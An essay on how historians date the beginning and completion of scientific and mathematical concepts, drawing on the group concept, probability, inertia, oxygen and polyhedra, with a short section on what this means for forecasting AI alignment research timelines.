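# Dating the start and end of concept formation in historical cases

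## What has to be dated, and why the dates matter

Concept formation is the process by which a vague or absent idea becomes one that specialists can state and use precisely. In science and mathematics it has often taken decades or centuries, but the time measured for any one concept depends on which events count as its start and end.

How long the concept of probability took to form depends on which events are chosen as the start and end. In *The Emergence of Probability*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) dates the modern concept to about 1660 and regards its emergence as complete about 53 years later, with a book by the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli published in 1713. A more familiar story begins in 1654, when Blaise Pascal wrote to Pierre Fermat about a gambling problem. Hacking calls this a legend in his chapter *Duality* (2006) because the problem was already old, though he thinks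 the legend holds some truth. *Classical probabilities, 1660–1840* (Gigerenzer, Swijtink and colleagues, 2013) opens with the same letter, despite the starting year in its title. If the concept is considered complete only when it has axioms, the end is 1933, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published them. The period from 1654 to 1933 is 279 years, more than five times as long as Hacking's.

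### Word, practice, concept, definition

Much of the disagreement arises because four things can appear at different times: the word specialists now use, the practice they would now describe with it, the concept itself, and a definition that says exactly what falls under the concept.

The word "probable" is much older than the modern concept of probability. According to Hacking, a probable opinion in the Renaissance was one that an authority or respected judges approved, whether or not any evidence supported it. Searching old books for the word will therefore date the concept too early. It can also miss a concept that went by another name. In 1845 the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy wrote about "conjugate systems of substitutions", which Évariste Galois had called groups. Some mathematicians kept Cauchy's phrase until about 1880, according to *The abstract group concept* in MacTutor,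 the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive.

Practice can precede theory by a long time. Dutch towns raised money by selling annuities, contracts that pay the buyer a regular income, long before Johan Hudde and Johan de Witt used mortality records to work out sound prices for them around 1670. The historian of science Daston (2007) makes the same distinction in *The History of Emergences*, her review of Hacking's book. She points out that people have always drawn inferences of the "red sky in the morning" kind, which Hacking never denied. He claimed that the concept of one thing being evidence for another emerged only in the seventeenth century.

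Galois used the concept of a group before he wrote down a definition. A group here is a collection of rearrangements (of the roots of an equation, say) in which carrying out any two in succession gives another in the collection. He calculated with groups throughout the paper on equations that he submitted to the Paris Academy in January 1831, but he didn't explain in it what a group was. *What Groups Were* (Neumann 1999) relates that the referee, Siméon Denis Poisson, had to work that out for himself, and he rejected the paper. Galois added a sentence explaining the term on the night of 29 May 1832, before the duel that killed him. The gap between using a concept and defining it can be much longer. In 2024, Quanta Magazine gave the number line as an example of a useful concept that can go millennia without a rigorous definition.

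A definition can also appear without the term it defines. In 1870, while working on a problem in number theory, the German mathematician Leopold Kronecker wrote down rules for a finite set in which any two elements, *a* and *b*, combine to give an element *ab* of the set. Neither the order nor the grouping of the elements affects the result, and if *b* and *c* differ, then *ab* and *ac* differ too. These rules are enough to make the set a group. Multiplying each element by a fixed *a* gives a different result every time, so, because the set is finite, the results include every element and *ax = b* always has a solution. It follows that the set has an identity (an element that changes nothing) and an inverse for each element. Kronecker never used the word "group" or connected his rules with Galois's work. Heinrich Weber made that connection in 1882.

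### Six markers, nine durations

Each of these events could serve as a date, and historians have used most of them. The table lists six markers that cover the main choices, three for the start and three for the end. Its last column applies them to the group concept, whose history is well studied.

| Marker | What it dates | The group concept |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor date (start) | The earliest text that anyone puts forward as containing the concept | 1799, Ruffini |
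| Problem date (start) | The first sustained work on the problem that the concept came to solve | 1770, Lagrange |
| Formulation date (start) | The first explicit general statement of the concept | 1854, Cayley |
| Definition date (end) | The first definition that specialists later judged adequate | 1882, Weber |
| Acceptance date (end) | The time when specialists took that definition as standard | after 1899 |
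| Revision date (end) | The latest substantive change in what specialists take the concept to mean, which may still lie ahead | about 1955 |

A precursor is an earlier author or text in which someone later claims to find a concept, or part of it. Paolo Ruffini qualifies for the group concept because MacTutor's editors see it clearly in his work, although he never defined it. The problem behind the concept was to tell which equations have solutions that can be written with ordinary arithmetic and roots, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange's long study of 1770 is a conventional starting point. Arthur Cayley made the first attempt at an abstract definition in 1854. Weber's definition of 1882 covered only finite groups, and in his textbook of the 1890s he noted that infinite groups need an explicit rule about inverses. The positive whole numbers under addition, for example, obey all of Kronecker's rules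 but have no inverses. Someone who requires the definition to cover infinite groups would therefore date it more than a decade later.

The two later end markers, acceptance and revision, are even less precise. Neumann quotes the American mathematician George Abram Miller, who in 1899 was still complaining that recent works defined "abstract group" badly and hoping that writers would come to agree. So acceptance came after 1899, but we can't tell from his complaint how long after. Statisticians call a date or duration censored when they know only that it lies beyond a bound or within an interval. According to MacTutor, "abstract group" had two meanings from roughly 1905 to 1955. It could mean a group defined by the modern axioms, or a group given by generators and relations, that is, by a few basic elements and the equations that hold between them. The end of that period can serve as the revision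 date, though someone could fairly object that only the terminology changed.

Any start can go with any end, so one concept has nine durations. In years, for groups:

| Start | To definition (1882) | To acceptance (after 1899) | To revision (about 1955) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem date (1770) | 112 | more than 129 | about 185 |
| Precursor date (1799) | 83 | more than 100 | about 156 |
| Formulation date (1854) | 28 | more than 45 | about 101 |

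The longest interval is more than six times the shortest. The choice of start matters slightly more than the choice of end here, since moving from the bottom row to the top adds 84 years and from the left column to the right about 73. Other concepts may not follow this pattern, and their markers may come in a different order from the one here, where the problem is older than the precursor.

### Why anyone wants a duration

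A historian can describe all of this without settling on a number of years, but forecasters have more need of one. Some of these forecasters work on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

One influential argument holds that alignment still lacks the concepts it needs. Nate Soares made this argument in *2018 Update*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. He argued that before people can solve a problem, they have to learn to think about it without talking nonsense, and that the history of science suggests this step is slow. His examples include Archimedes, who could do useful work in calculus thousands of years before people could teach it to each other, and Michael Faraday, whose hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into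 a few lines of mathematics. Soares wrote that "we are currently confused about how to precisely name" the alignment problem. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* had drawn a similar parallel in 2013 with causality, which philosophers discussed for centuries before Judea Pearl and others developed usable mathematics for it in the 1990s.

Neither text converts its examples into a number of years for alignment. To do that, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases considered similar enough to a new case to predict it. The reference class yields a prior, a probability estimate that comes before any evidence specific to the new case. If half the concepts in the class took more than a century to form, the prior gives even odds that the next one will too. But the group concept took 28 years or 185, depending on which markers are used for its start and end, so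 it could fall on either side of a century, and the same may be true of every other concept in the class. A forecaster could therefore get a different prior from the same cases by changing the markers.

Forecasters do use different kinds of events as starting points. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026), which compares alignment with earlier projects mainly by the amount of labour they took, counts steam-engine safety from the first ideas about steam power around 1700, the Apollo programme from the rocket equation, and alignment from a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) suggested that making superhuman systems safe could take at least half as long as the more than 60 years since people first proposed and studied artificial intelligence, so a different start date for the field would directly change his estimate.

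Not everyone accepts that alignment depends on a missing concept. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) disputes that the work is nearly over, but reports that some researchers now think most of it is done. If they are right, a prior from slow historical cases is little help in predicting the work that remains.

### Conjectures have a posing date

Durations are much easier to measure for conjectures, which are precise mathematical statements proposed without proof. André Weil posed his conjectures about counting the solutions of equations in 1949, and mathematicians proved them within a few decades. In 1971 Stephen Cook framed the P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That question is still open, and we can calculate how long it has stood by subtracting 1971 from the current year, without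 a theory of precursors.

A concept has no posing date, because nobody can pose the question precisely without already having the concept. Nobody in 1600 could have asked colleagues to find axioms for probability in the modern sense. Daston remarks that people have not traditionally supposed that the kind of concepts Hacking studied have birth and death dates. If Soares described alignment correctly, it belongs with these concepts, and the tidy record of how long mathematicians take to settle conjectures is a poor guide to how long alignment will take. The 2026 comparison nevertheless includes P versus NP alongside steam engines and Apollo.

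### Where the views divide

Three disagreements lie behind most disputes over dates. The oldest is about precursors. Norbert Meusnier's *L'émergence d'une mathématique du probable au XVIIe siècle* compares the seventeenth-century mathematics of the probable with surviving traces of people quantifying the probable in the fourteenth. The start date moves by about three hundred years depending on whether those traces belong to the concept's history or its prehistory. For groups, the difference can be far larger. Miller noticed in 1935 that a special form of the equation *ax = b*, one ingredient of the group axioms, already appears in the Rhind Papyrus, an Egyptian text from the second millennium BC. Neumann finds the remark hard to make sense of, and a single ingredient is hardly the concept. His own test is influence. He begins with Galois and Cauchy and leaves Ruffini out, because Ruffini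 seems to have had little direct effect on his successors beyond prompting Cauchy to study substitutions. MacTutor's editors reply that Cauchy had clearly read Ruffini's work and praised it in a letter of 1821. So even two accounts based on influence can differ by thirty years.

People also disagree about how much an author must have understood to get credit for a concept. Galois and Cauchy both defined groups by one property, that combining two members gives a member. For finite collections of rearrangements the other properties follow automatically, so this definition worked for what they were studying. It is harder to say whether it was the modern concept, which also covers numbers, matrices and much else. Cayley seems to have seen that the concept could extend beyond rearrangements. MacTutor's *The development of group theory* credits him with realising that matrices could form groups,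 and adds that his papers of 1854 had little impact until he came back to the subject in 1878. But the definition he printed was muddled, and Neumann doubts that it was much more general than what Galois and Cauchy had in mind. A historian who gives credit for insight will therefore pick 1854, while one who requires a definition that works will pick 1882 or later.

A concept may also never be finished. Daston notes that Kolmogorov's axioms, which look like a natural end point for probability, are consistent with two different meanings of the word, a degree of belief and a long-run frequency. Someone who thinks that a finished concept of probability must choose between them will say that 1933 settled the mathematics but left the concept open. Royal Holloway's *History of probability* records that Kolmogorov also made substantial changes to his text for the second Russian edition of 1974, though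 new wording need not mean a new concept. Neumann's complaints about the standard textbook axioms for groups include that the rule about combining two members is redundant once an operation is properly defined, and no mathematician would conclude from this that the concept of a group is still being formed.

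## When does a concept begin? Precursors, breaks and extended episodes

The argument over Ruffini moves the start of the group concept by about thirty years, but historians of mechanics have had a similar argument about inertia in which the candidate starting dates are centuries apart. Inertia is the tendency of a body to stay at rest, or to keep moving in a straight line at a steady speed, unless a force acts on it. Isaac Newton made it his first law of motion in 1687, and Pierre Gassendi and René Descartes had both printed versions of the rule in the 1640s. But in the mid-fourteenth century Jean Buridan, who taught philosophy in Paris, held that a thrown stone keeps going because of something it carries with it, and that it would go on indefinitely if nothing resisted it. Inertia took well over three hundred years to form if Buridan had an early form of the concept, but it may have taken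 about 45 if he was answering a different question.

### Duhem and the Paris philosophers

The French physicist Pierre Duhem began studying medieval science in the early 1900s, when most historians thought that physics had barely advanced between the Greeks and Galileo. While writing a history of statics, he found medieval manuscripts on levers and weights that didn't fit this view, and he spent much of the rest of his life reading other medieval manuscripts. He gave the third volume of his studies of Leonardo da Vinci, published in 1913, a subtitle that means "The Parisian precursors of Galileo".

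Buridan's question came from Aristotle, who taught that a moving thing needs a mover in contact with it. A stone in flight has left the thrower's hand, so Aristotle said that the air pushes it along. Buridan pointed out that a smith's wheel keeps turning after the smith lets go, although it stays in place and leaves no space behind it for air to rush into. A lance with a pointed tail also flies as well as one with a blunt tail, although the air has much less to push against. He proposed that the thrower gives the stone an "impetus", a power to keep moving, which is greater the faster the throw and the more matter the stone contains. Air resistance and the stone's weight wear the impetus down. He argued that nothing resists the heavens, so God could have given the celestial spheres an impetus at the creation and left them to turn.

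Duhem saw later mechanics in Buridan's impetus. Like momentum, it depends on speed and quantity of matter, and it keeps Buridan's heavens moving with no outside push. Duhem also argued that these ideas were passed down. Albert of Saxony and Nicole Oresme taught related ideas in Paris after Buridan, and their works circulated for generations. Duhem found traces of them in Leonardo's notebooks, and he pointed to notes from Galileo's youth that refer to the "Parisian doctors". If each of these men learned from earlier ones and changed the ideas only a little, nobody took a step large enough to count as the beginning, and a historian who starts with Galileo leaves out the first half of the work.

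This is a claim about who read what, so evidence can count against it. That makes it much better than Miller's remark about the Rhind Papyrus, since nobody supposes that Cayley learned about groups from that papyrus. It also uses the test of influence that Neumann applied to Ruffini.

But the series goes back further than Buridan. John Philoponus, writing in Alexandria in the sixth century, had already argued that a thrower gives the projectile a power of its own, and the Persian philosopher Avicenna developed a related idea in the eleventh. Both were responding to Aristotle, and so was Buridan. If influence is enough to give someone a place in the history of inertia, that history starts with Aristotle in the fourth century BC, even though he denied inertia. Duhem once wrote that if he had to choose a date for the birth of modern science, it would be 1277, when the bishop of Paris condemned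 219 propositions that scholars at the university were discussing, many of them from Aristotelian philosophy. He thought the condemnation had freed philosophers to consider possibilities that Aristotle had ruled out. This is an odd choice for a believer in continuity, because it makes modern science begin with a break from earlier thought.

### Canguilhem's argument against precursors

The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem thought historians should give up the idea of precursors altogether. He called the habit of looking for them the "virus of the precursor". Silveira (2024), in *Georges Canguilhem y la Epistemología Histórica*, quotes him as saying that taking pleasure in finding and celebrating precursors is the clearest symptom of ineptitude in the critical study of knowledge.

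Canguilhem's argument in *A Vital Rationalist*, an English selection of his work, starts from what a historian of science studies. He explains that a crystal is what it is whatever anyone writes about it, and that a crystallographer can ignore old books. The historian studies those books. What their authors wrote depended on their questions and methods, and changed with them.

Canguilhem concluded that the precursor is an artefact, a false historical object. A precursor would be someone who got part of the way to a result that another person reached later, so he would belong both to his own period and to the later one. To place him in the later period, the historian has to move his text from the discussion for which he wrote it into another, as though this made no difference to its meaning. But if such moves never made a difference, it wouldn't matter when anyone had an idea. Science would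 consist of timeless truths that people happened to reach on different dates, and it would have a historical dimension "only in appearance", as Canguilhem puts it in a passage quoted in *El objeto de la historia de la ciencia* (Moro Abadía, 2009).

The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Even if most ideas depend on their period, a few may have moved from one period to another intact. Silveira reports that Canguilhem himself thought a single concept can serve in quite different theories. His example was motion, which could be the same concept in parts of Aristotle's mechanics and Galileo's even though the two men explained falling bodies differently. The argument does support a rule about the burden of proof. Historians who claim that a concept continued from one period to another must show that it is the same concept, just as, in Canguilhem's comparison, one should make sure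 that two stretches of road are the same road before joining them end to end.

He applied the rule to Aristarchus, the Greek astronomer who put the Sun at the centre of the universe some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Moving the centre, he argued, also means giving up an absolute up and down, changing the size of the universe and composing a whole system. In his view, the two men put the Sun at the centre for different reasons and within different systems. This isn't his best example, because Archimedes reports that Aristarchus did make the universe far larger, so Aristarchus seems to have seen at least that consequence of his idea.

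Heredity is a much better example. Many historians of biology have treated Pierre Louis de Maupertuis as a forerunner of genetics. In his *Vénus physique* of 1745, he discussed how parents pass on normal and abnormal traits, and he explained hybrids as the result of particles from both parents combining. He also used probability to ask whether an abnormality appeared in one family too often to be a coincidence. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, so dating the concept from Maupertuis would add 121 years to its history.

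Canguilhem asked what Maupertuis and Mendel were each trying to find out. Mendel treated a character, such as the colour of a seed, as a unit that could combine with any number of others, and he counted how often it appeared in successive generations. He crossed plants to separate characters, which is why he needed large samples. He took no interest in how embryos develop or in the differences between the sexes. Earlier writers on heredity cared about both, partly because they bore on disputes about paternity, legitimacy and the purity of noble blood. Canguilhem found no precedent for Mendel's problem in any earlier writing, which suggests that Maupertuis was not working on it.

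Canguilhem also had an explanation of where precursors come from. His 1966 Montreal lecture, which Moro Abadía translated, describes a scientist whose result is so strange that his contemporaries won't support it. The scientist looks for support in the past instead, and so "an inventor invents his predecessors". Canguilhem's example was Hugo de Vries, who rediscovered Mendel's laws and then discovered Mendel. But Mendel really had found the laws, so a scientist's motive for seeking predecessors doesn't show that he had none.

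Canguilhem nevertheless dated a concept himself. He wrote a book on the reflex, the kind of involuntary movement a doctor tests by tapping a knee, which many historians had credited to Descartes. According to Schmidgen's reconstruction in *Concepts have a life of their own*, Canguilhem required three things of an originator: a description of the phenomenon, a word for it, and a definition connecting the two. In one article of *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes described how the eye shuts when something comes suddenly towards it, which is a reflex, but he had no word for it. In another he wrote of "reflected" spirits, but he was describing much more complicated behaviour. He couldn't easily have connected the two passages, because nothing is reflected in his account of how nerves work. He thought that a sensation pulls on a nerve like a rope on a church bell, while a movement depends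 on fluid flowing to the muscle like air into an organ pipe.

The English physician Thomas Willis did think that something went in and came back. He wrote constantly of reflection, reflux and echo, explained what he meant, and gave scratching an itch as an example. Canguilhem therefore began the history of the reflex with Willis, in the last third of the seventeenth century, and estimated that the concept took more than 150 years to become an established fact. The choice between Descartes and Willis mattered a great deal to Canguilhem because physiologists who regarded the body as a machine had adopted Descartes as their ancestor. It has much less effect on the length of the episode, since Willis published the relevant treatise in 1670, only 21 years after *The Passions of the Soul*.

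### How big is a break?

Alexandre Koyré argued for a break in mechanics, and Canguilhem acknowledged him as the main source of his own criticism of precursors. Koyré observed that nobody thinks of himself as someone else's forerunner, and that treating him as one is likely to make us misunderstand him. In his *Études galiléennes* of 1939 he argued that the concept of inertia could not have developed out of impetus. Buridan's impetus is a cause that keeps a thrown stone moving, so it still answers Aristotle's question about what keeps a body in motion. Someone who accepts inertia no longer asks that question, because steady motion in a straight line is a state, like rest, and only a change in it needs a cause.

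Koyré thought that the concept of inertia required a different picture of the world, in which a body with nothing around it moves through a space that is the same in every direction and has no natural places for things to fall towards. Buridan was far from this picture, since he thought impetus carries a smith's wheel round in a circle as readily as it carries a stone forward. Galileo used a form of impetus theory when he was young and later abandoned it, but in Koyré's reading he still didn't quite arrive at inertia, because he couldn't think of bodies as having no weight. Canguilhem quotes Koyré's reply to Duhem that "a revolution is still a revolution", however well people have prepared the ground, and that the apparent continuity of physics since the Middle Ages is an illusion.

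This seems right about inertia. Duhem could show that Galileo's generation knew about impetus, but knowing a theory and giving it up isn't the same as extending it. Buridan still seems to have made a difference. He moved the source of the motion from the air into the stone, and it's hard to see how anyone would have come to think that the stone needed no source at all without some such step.

Anyone who dates concepts by breaks also has to say how large a change must be to count as one, and neither Koyré nor Canguilhem gave a measure. Canguilhem thought that Koyré had overstated the change in Galileo, and he agreed with the Italian philosopher Ludovico Geymonat that Koyré had neglected what Galileo kept from the Aristotelian tradition. Canguilhem wrote that a theory is woven of many strands, some new and some from older fabrics. He expected to find a series of partial insights more often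 than a single dramatic change, even in one person's work. The question of how large a change must be also applies to Hacking's date of about 1660 for probability.

Identifying a break can depend on hindsight too. Canguilhem, who criticised the search for precursors, looked for the point at which biologists left eighteenth-century natural history behind, and found it barely perceptible in the early years after Darwin. What he could see of it, he saw because of the later rise of genetics and molecular biology, just as Duhem needed later knowledge to notice Buridan. Canguilhem also accepted that a historian of mathematics has to take a provisional definition of the subject from living mathematicians, and that the relation between Archimedes' methods and modern calculus therefore looks different today than it did in the eighteenth century. Moro Abadía thinks Canguilhem never entirely resolved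 the tension between understanding the past in its own terms and selecting from it by present standards.

### Skinner on doctrines that nobody yet held

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, made a similar argument in "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969). He complained that historians often start from a fully developed doctrine and look for it in older books. They credit an author with an early version if they find a remark that resembles part of the doctrine, and may criticise him for leaving it out if they don't.

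One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who contrasted the ruler's executive role with the people's role as lawmaker. Some modern readers have found in Marsilius the doctrine that liberty depends on separating these powers. Skinner replied that the doctrine grew out of an argument about how the Romans lost their freedom when the Republic became an empire, and that this argument began roughly two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius therefore could not have meant to contribute to it. To know what an author meant, Skinner argued, we have to know what he was doing in writing as he did, whether attacking an opponent, defending a patron or answering a question, and this depends on the disputes of his time. A text may also matter later for reasons its author could not have known. Historians who treat this later significance as part of the text's meaning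 end up in endless arguments over whether an idea had "really emerged" by some date.

Skinner also set out three conditions for showing influence. The two doctrines must be genuinely similar, the later author must not have been able to find the idea anywhere else, and he must be unlikely to have thought of it himself. Few historical claims meet this standard. Duhem's would have trouble meeting the second condition, because by Galileo's time a student could have learned about impetus from many teachers and books.

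Skinner's argument may be less of a problem for mathematical concepts than for political doctrines. He held that we can't say someone meant or did something if he could never have accepted that description as correct. Galois would presumably have accepted that he was calculating with groups, since he supplied the word. Kronecker never mentioned groups in 1870, but we can easily imagine him agreeing, after a few minutes' explanation, that his rules described finite ones. Before Marsilius could agree to a comparable description, we would have to explain two centuries of later politics to him. The test separates some precursors from others, but it leaves much to judgement because it sets no limit on how much we may explain.

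### Oxygen, 1774 to 1777

Duhem and Koyré disagreed about which text came first. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) doubted that there has to be a first moment. He argued that discovering a new kind of thing requires recognising both that something is there and what it is. These two recognitions usually happen at different times, often to different people, and the work of getting from one to the other is part of the discovery.

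Kuhn's main example is oxygen. Chemists of the early 1770s explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release into the air. In this theory, air that already contained a lot of phlogiston could take up little more, so a flame in it soon went out. Of the three claimants to the discovery of oxygen, Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample. Kuhn set him aside because he published only after others had repeatedly announced the gas, and so had no effect on what happened. The other two claimants obtained the gas by heating red oxide of mercury.

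| Year | Chemist | What he took the gas to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1774 | Joseph Priestley | Nitrous oxide, a gas he already knew |
| Early 1775 | Antoine Lavoisier | Ordinary air, but purer and easier to breathe |
| 1775 | Priestley | Ordinary air with less than its usual phlogiston |
| 1777 | Lavoisier | A distinct gas, one of the two main parts of the atmosphere |

Priestley has a good claim to the discovery of oxygen if isolating the gas is enough. But his sample was impure, and if impure samples count, everyone who ever bottled air discovered oxygen. If the discoverer must also know what he has, Priestley doesn't qualify, because he never accepted that it was a separate gas. Lavoisier knew this by 1777, but for the rest of his life he believed that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity" and that it became a gas only by combining with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept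 the principle of acidity until after 1810, and caloric survived until the 1860s. If the conception must be free of mistakes, oxygen was discovered long after it had become a standard chemical. Kuhn left open how correct a conception has to be, which is a question about when a concept is finished. He would say only that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that somebody had by 1777 or shortly afterwards.

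The standard test for air also contributed to the delay. Both men mixed two volumes of their gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Experience had taught them that ordinary air left one volume and that anything else left more. The new gas left about one volume, so they took it for air. With so little nitric oxide, the reaction stopped long before the oxygen ran out. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. As Kuhn put it, anyone who trusted the standard test had already assumed that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

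Further reading might narrow a censored date, such as "after 1899" for the acceptance of the group axioms, but Kuhn didn't think it would narrow these three years for oxygen. Schindler's *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* quotes Kuhn's article in *Science* from the same year, which said that questions about where and when such a discovery happened would often have no answer even if the historian had every conceivable piece of data.

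Other discoveries do have dates. Chemists of the late nineteenth century looked for new elements to fill the gaps in the periodic table, and when they found one they knew what it was. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Schindler calls such cases "what-that" discoveries, because scientists know what the thing is before they know that it exists. Oxygen and X-rays are "that-what" discoveries, in which a surprising observation comes before the understanding. Because the understanding comes first in a what-that discovery, the date of detection can serve as the date of discovery.

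But Schindler adds that what-that discoveries are extended too, if one counts from when scientists worked out what they were looking for. The discovery of the Higgs boson has a precise date, 2012, because physicists had finished the conceptual work decades earlier. Kuhn could date exactly only the part that came after the concept. We therefore can't infer from a date like 2012 how long the concept took to form, just as we can't from the date a conjecture was posed.

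An extended episode may last only weeks. On 8 November 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen noticed that a screen across his laboratory was glowing when it shouldn't have been, and by 28 December he had satisfied himself that a new kind of ray was responsible. Kuhn wouldn't place the discovery at the first glow, since at least one other investigator had seen such a glow and discovered nothing. Nor would he place it in the last week, when Röntgen was exploring rays he had already found. In a longer episode, physicists and chemists studied the fission of uranium for almost five years before recognising it, partly because they had chosen chemical tests for the wrong elements.

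Seven weeks, three years and five years are far shorter than the 112 years from Lagrange to Weber, mainly because of where Kuhn starts counting. For him, an episode begins when someone notices an anomaly, a result that accepted theory or practice gave them no reason to expect. That moment can be hard to date. Lavoisier had already deposited a sealed note with the French Academy in 1772 recording that burning bodies absorb part of the air, and Kuhn thought this earlier suspicion helped Lavoisier understand Priestley's gas. Counting from the note lengthens the episode from three years to five. The red oxide of mercury had puzzled people since the alchemists of the Renaissance.

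Kuhn also built the account on natural science, and his examples in the chapter are oxygen, X-rays and the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Schindler notes that the chapter deals with the discovery of objects, although Kuhn wrote about the discovery of ideas elsewhere and later published a book about how Max Planck came to the energy quantum. It is not obvious what the account implies for a concept such as the group. The nearest equivalent to Priestley's impure sample of oxygen is Galois's use of groups before anyone had defined them in general. The case is similar enough to that of Priestley and Lavoisier to make the comparison useful, but mathematicians had no anomaly to alert them. Lagrange, for instance, was working on an old and respectable problem.

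### Schaffer and the discoveries of 1781 and 1783

Schaffer (1986), in *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy*, accepted Kuhn's point about oxygen but thought Kuhn should have gone further. Kuhn identified discoverers by their awareness of an anomaly. Schaffer objected, drawing on the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, that we know a result counted as an anomaly only because the person who dwelt on it later became known as a discoverer. In Schaffer's own account, "discovery" is a label that a research community attaches to an event afterwards, and by doing so the community endorses the methods that produced the event.

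The planet Uranus is his clearest case. On 13 March 1781 William Herschel, observing from Bath, recorded "a curious either Nebulous Star or perhaps a Comet". If seeing the object is enough, Herschel was not the first to discover it, because the French astronomer Pierre Charles Le Monnier had recorded it six times within nine nights in January 1769 and taken it for a star. If the discoverer has to know that it's a planet, Herschel was still not the first, since he went on calling it a comet until the spring of 1782. Nevil Maskelyne had used the word "planet" in April 1781, but in November he still wrote that nobody could be certain what it was. Astronomers nevertheless credited Herschel with the discovery and dated it to 13 March 1781, when he thought he had found a comet.

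Lavoisier had more influence over how others dated his work. He presented his experiments on the red oxide to the Academy on 26 April 1775. The following February he still called the gas "the dephlogisticated air of M. Prisley" in his notebook. In 1783 he published an account that placed his discovery in the spring of 1775. He claimed to have found why metals gain weight when heated in air, and he complained that his opponents had managed to find "the first germ of this discovery" in Georg Ernst Stahl, the founder of the phlogiston theory. He answered this use of a precursor by moving his own date back. Schaffer advises historians to study such stories but not to use them to decide who discovered what.

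The philosopher Noretta Koertge had proposed avoiding the problem by asking who first established a particular statement instead of who discovered a thing. She suggested that Priestley discovered that the red oxide, when heated, gives off a gas that supports burning, and that Lavoisier discovered that the oxide breaks down and releases it. Schaffer answered that there is no first statement to identify, because Lavoisier kept revising what he said he had found, and chemists at the time disagreed about what "supports burning" meant and how to test it.

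Schaffer seems to have proved less than this. The notebook entry of February 1776 is good evidence that Lavoisier had not yet separated his gas from Priestley's, although he may only have been using a convenient name for it. Combined with the papers of 1777, it narrows the period in which he changed his mind to less than two years. Schaffer has shown that a scientist's own later account is poor evidence for a date, but he did so by comparing that account with more reliably dated documents. The astronomers also could not have credited Herschel with just any discovery. Herschel at first claimed that his comet was approaching the Earth and was nearer than the Sun, and they had to reject both statements because the object was moving away and lay beyond Saturn.

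### The start dates that follow

If a table needs a single year, Duhem's view supports the precursor date. The historian then has to count only authors whom later ones read, directly or through others, a restriction Duhem didn't always state, and still has to decide how far back to go. Koyré's and Canguilhem's views support the formulation date. Canguilhem's three requirements are stricter than the definition of that marker, since he wanted the word as well as a general statement. Applied to the group concept, they would rule out Kronecker, who didn't use the word, but not Cayley.

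Inertia shows how much depends on the choice of start date. The table counts years up to Newton's law of 1687, which can serve as the definition date.

| Start | When | Years to 1687 |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle on thrown objects (problem date) | Fourth century BC | about 2,000 |
| Philoponus (precursor date, with no limit on the series) | Sixth century | more than 1,100 |
| Buridan (precursor date, as Duhem would have it) | About 1350 | about 340 |
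| Gassendi and Descartes (formulation date) | 1640s | about 45 |

The top row treats the flight of a stone as the problem that inertia solved. Koyré would have objected that Newton's contemporaries had stopped asking what keeps the stone moving, so the concept replaced Aristotle's problem rather than solving it. If he was right, the problem date for inertia has to come from a later problem, perhaps why we don't notice the Earth moving, which became pressing after Copernicus published in 1543. This would cut the duration from about 2,000 years to 144.

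Skinner would refuse to date a doctrine apart from the people who used it. He would let us date when someone made a particular move in a dispute, which comes closest to a problem date, provided the historian can show that later authors were engaged in the same dispute. Kuhn also comes closest to the problem date, but in a narrow form, because he puts the start at the point when investigators notice that something has gone wrong. For oxygen, that is 1774, or 1772 if Lavoisier's sealed note counts. Kuhn would insist on dating the discovery itself to a period rather than a point.

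Schaffer offers no marker for the start of a concept. He would most trust the date on which a community agreed to call something a discovery, but that belongs with the acceptance date, at the end of the interval.

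## When is a concept finished?

The agreement that Schaffer trusted is one possible end point for a concept. But specialists can use a concept for centuries before anyone defines it well, and they can agree on a definition that later causes problems. Both happened with the polyhedron, a solid with flat faces and straight edges, such as a cube or a pyramid. Euclid defined the cube, the pyramid and the prism, but he never defined "polyhedron", though he sometimes used the word. Mathematicians proved theorems about polyhedra for some two thousand years without a general definition.

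In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Lakatos (1963) told what happened next as a classroom dialogue, with the real history in the footnotes. Mathematicians who tried to prove the formula found that they didn't agree on what a polyhedron was.

### An adequate definition

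In 1794 Adrien-Marie Legendre called any solid bounded by flat faces a polyhedron, much as Euler had done. In 1811 Cauchy offered a proof that the numbers of corners, edges and faces of all such solids satisfy Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. In Lakatos's version of the proof, the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cutting out one face lowers V − E + F by one, and the rest can then be stretched flat. Diagonals are drawn until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. The triangles are then removed one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face, so the total again stays the same. For the last triangle the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

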